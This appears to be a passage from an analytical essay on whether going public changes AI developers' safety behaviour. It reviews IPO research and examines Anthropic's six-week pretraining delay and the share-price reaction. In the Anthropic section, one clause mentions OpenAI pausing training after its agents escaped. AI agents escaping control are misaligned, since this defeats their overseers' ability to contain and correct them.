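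On paper, OpenAI's mission has the strongest legal protection of the three. Other shareholders can't overrule the Foundation's choice of new directors, and two states can sue if it neglects its purpose. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than most of the Foundation's directors, but they have less power while the founders remain. Anthropic's safety record therefore depends heavily on what its founders want, and they have so far been unusually willing to talk about the dangers of their product.

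Public benefit status can mean little if no one outside management defends it. Musk set up xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, and the company had dropped that status by May 2024, long before SpaceX bought it. To do the same, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would first have to give California 21 days' notice of the change to the company's mission.

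## What going public does to research and conduct

OpenAI's legal safeguards leave its directors and staff a lot of discretion, and a listing might change how they use it. Economists who have studied thousands of other companies find that, on average, research becomes more cautious after an IPO, although companies that depend on outside money often invest more once listed. There is much less evidence on whether companies take more risks with other people's safety after listing.

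### Inventors before and after an IPO

Comparing listed companies with private ones can mislead, because companies choose when to list. Many go public just after their best invention, so their later work would probably look worse even if they had stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore covers only companies that had filed for a US IPO. Between 1985 and 2003, 1,478 companies with patents completed their offering and 323 withdrew it.

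The companies that withdrew might still have been weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing, when banks collect orders. A falling index makes a company more likely to withdraw but probably has no other effect on the quality of its research years later, so these movements work rather like a lottery that decides which companies list.

Suppose 100 companies file to go public just before the index rises, and 100 similar ones file just before it falls. Ninety of the first group go public, but only 70 of the second. Later, other inventors cite the first group's patents 8% less often on average. The two groups differ only in those 20 extra listings, so each listing must have reduced citations by about 40% (8% divided by 20%).

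Bernstein's estimate was also about 40%, compared with 50% in his 2011 draft. The companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors built on them less. Skilled inventors left after the IPO, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly offset this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Patents from the acquired firms made up almost a third of the companies' portfolios in the five years after listing.

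OpenAI might change less than these companies did. Its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, so people who wanted to cash out and leave have already had a chance. It also already buys other companies. Most of the companies in the study were far smaller, and patents are a poor record of AI research, which developers tend to publish as papers or keep secret. But Bernstein's method measures the effect on companies whose decision to list depended on the market, and OpenAI resembles them in that the fall in SpaceX's shares influenced its decision to wait.

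More cautious research could be good or bad for safety. A company that avoids unproven ideas might be slower to build new and dangerous kinds of AI. It might also cut long-term safety research, which is uncertain and may never earn anything.

Consumer goods show a similar pattern. *Going Public* (Wies and Moorman, 2015) studied about 40,000 product launches by makers of packaged goods such as food. After an IPO, companies launched more products in more varieties, but fewer breakthroughs. A yoghurt maker might bring out six new flavours instead of inventing a new kind of food. This study doesn't rely on patents, so the two results support each other. If OpenAI followed the same pattern, it would release more models with smaller improvements, and its safety testers would have more releases to check.

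### Quarterly targets and long-term spending

Listed companies also seem to invest less. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed and private US companies of similar size in the same industries. It used around 300,000 annual records of private companies from 2001 to 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. Private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, while listed ones invested 3.7%. Listed companies' investment also responded less when opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

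That last detail suggests that shareholder pressure is part of the cause. But nothing like Bernstein's lottery determined which companies were listed, and matching them by size and industry can miss other differences. Asker and colleagues also assumed that private companies with few owners face less pressure for quick results. OpenAI is private but has taken more than $180 billion from outside investors, so it may already behave more like the listed companies.

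Managers have admitted to this kind of short-term thinking. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at listed companies. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if it meant losing some value, and 78% would give up value to make earnings look smoother.

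Cutting safety testing, like cutting maintenance, saves money now, and any harm comes later. The survey recorded what executives said they would do rather than what they did, though people seldom exaggerate conduct that makes them look bad. Its findings apply less directly to OpenAI, which has no profits to protect. For several years, investors will probably judge OpenAI mainly on revenue growth, so they are more likely to push for earlier launches than for smaller research budgets.

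Other studies have found that listed companies invest more when projects need a lot of money. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard examined 74,670 US natural gas projects in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016). When opportunities improved, private companies drilled more of the cheap wells but not the expensive ones. They sold the expensive projects to listed companies, which could raise the money. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu, in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), found that listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than private ones in industries that rely on outside finance, but found no such advantage in other industries.

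These two studies are a closer match for OpenAI than the average company in the other samples, because buying compute takes even more capital than drilling for gas. They suggest that a listed OpenAI would build more, and sooner. For people who think AI is advancing too fast, that is more worrying than a drop in originality.

### Injuries and pollution

None of these studies measures harm to anyone outside the company. Research on workplace injuries and pollution comes closer, since a company can save money on both by accepting more risk to others.

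Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared official US injury records with analysts' profit forecasts in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). Injury rates were 5 to 15% higher at companies that only just met or beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it easily. Managers about to miss a forecast may be speeding up work or spending less on safety. An unusually busy year could also raise profits and injuries, but it would not obviously explain why injury rates were highest at companies that only just met or beat the forecast.

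Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injury rates fell and stayed lower after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The end of pressure for quarterly results may explain only part of the drop, because the new owners may also have changed management and equipment.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones, and the environmental regulator was less likely to penalize them. But private companies backed by investment funds were no different from listed ones. This suggests that outside investors who want a return influence pollution more than a stock listing does, and OpenAI has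 had such investors for years. Unlike most fund-backed companies, though, it is controlled by a nonprofit.

The comparison with AI is loose because regulators have counted injuries and emissions for decades and can fine the companies responsible, while AI developers have few agreed ways to measure near misses. Managers under pressure might cut more corners where no one tracks such incidents.

### Companies with a mission

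OpenAI would list as a public benefit corporation, and too few of these have gone public for a study like Bernstein's. The first large one, the university operator Laureate Education, listed only in 2017. Most of the others, such as the insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms, are consumer or software businesses that have little in common with an AI developer.

The craft marketplace Etsy is a well-known warning, although it was never a public benefit corporation. When it listed in 2015, it held a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab for its social and environmental standards. Two years later, under pressure from an activist investor, its board replaced the chief executive and the company cut more than 200 jobs. Etsy then gave up the certificate because keeping it would have required becoming a public benefit corporation. Investors would find it harder to force a similar change at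 OpenAI, because its board is appointed by the Foundation, not elected by shareholders as Etsy's was.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Among listed companies whose main business is frontier AI, only Anthropic has so far publicly slowed its own work for safety. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still opposed stopping AI development.

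Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which had delayed some launches. More than 100 staff were moving from building models to safety and security work.

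Anthropic had warned investors about this kind of conflict in its prospectus, though not about this decision. On the cover, it stated that directors must balance investors' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". It also warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, and that its success depended on having the best models, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A month later Anthropic slowed down alone, at least slightly, contrary to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

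The shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, but they had already started rising.

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | What investors knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | $82.79 | – | No announcement yet |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11% | No announcement yet |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +16% | Amodei's essay, and rumours about revenue and encryption |

The wider market explains little of Anthropic's rise on 30 November, because the Nasdaq Composite gained only 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when trading opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). More than half of the day's gain came later, although investors could read the essay before the market opened.

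Investors had other reasons to buy that morning. A well-known technology leaker had posted that Anthropic's November revenue beat expectations, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). The chip analyst Jeff Pu expected annualized revenue to grow about 10% in November, from $81 billion at the end of October. Nolan also reported rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

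The share price can't show whether investors minded the delay, because the shares had already moved by 9% or more on several of their first seven trading days. If the next model were to raise Anthropic's sales by 20%, launching it six weeks late would cost roughly $1.9 billion at October's rate of revenue, or around 0.15% of the company's value on the previous trading day. Nobody could detect an effect that small among such large swings. The delay could cost far more if customers moved to a rival for good, but even a 3% fall would have been hard to detect.

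The delay may also have been too small to test how much caution shareholders will accept. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to train the model.

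Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on future models. If Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development, and their accuracy depends on that model's assumptions.

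Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may take away much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when anyone builds a dangerous model.

The timing also weakens the case as evidence about listed companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided on the delay "recently", and training had been due to start in November, so executives may have made the decision before the shares began trading. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its initial share sale and didn't need to please investors to pay its bills. It had not yet published any quarterly results as a listed company. Its founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its prospectus, so unhappy investors could do little except sell.

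Anthropic was also under pressure to be more careful. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI developer. Its executives may have been responding to these critics as much as resisting shareholders. A private company can react the same way, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents escaped in the summer.

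The delay shows that a listed developer can slow down voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about whether one would do so if waiting meant losing a large part of a year's sales or if its shares were falling.

January could be a better test. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. In the same month, its lock-up releases another 656 million shares, many of which may belong to employees hoping to sell at a good price.
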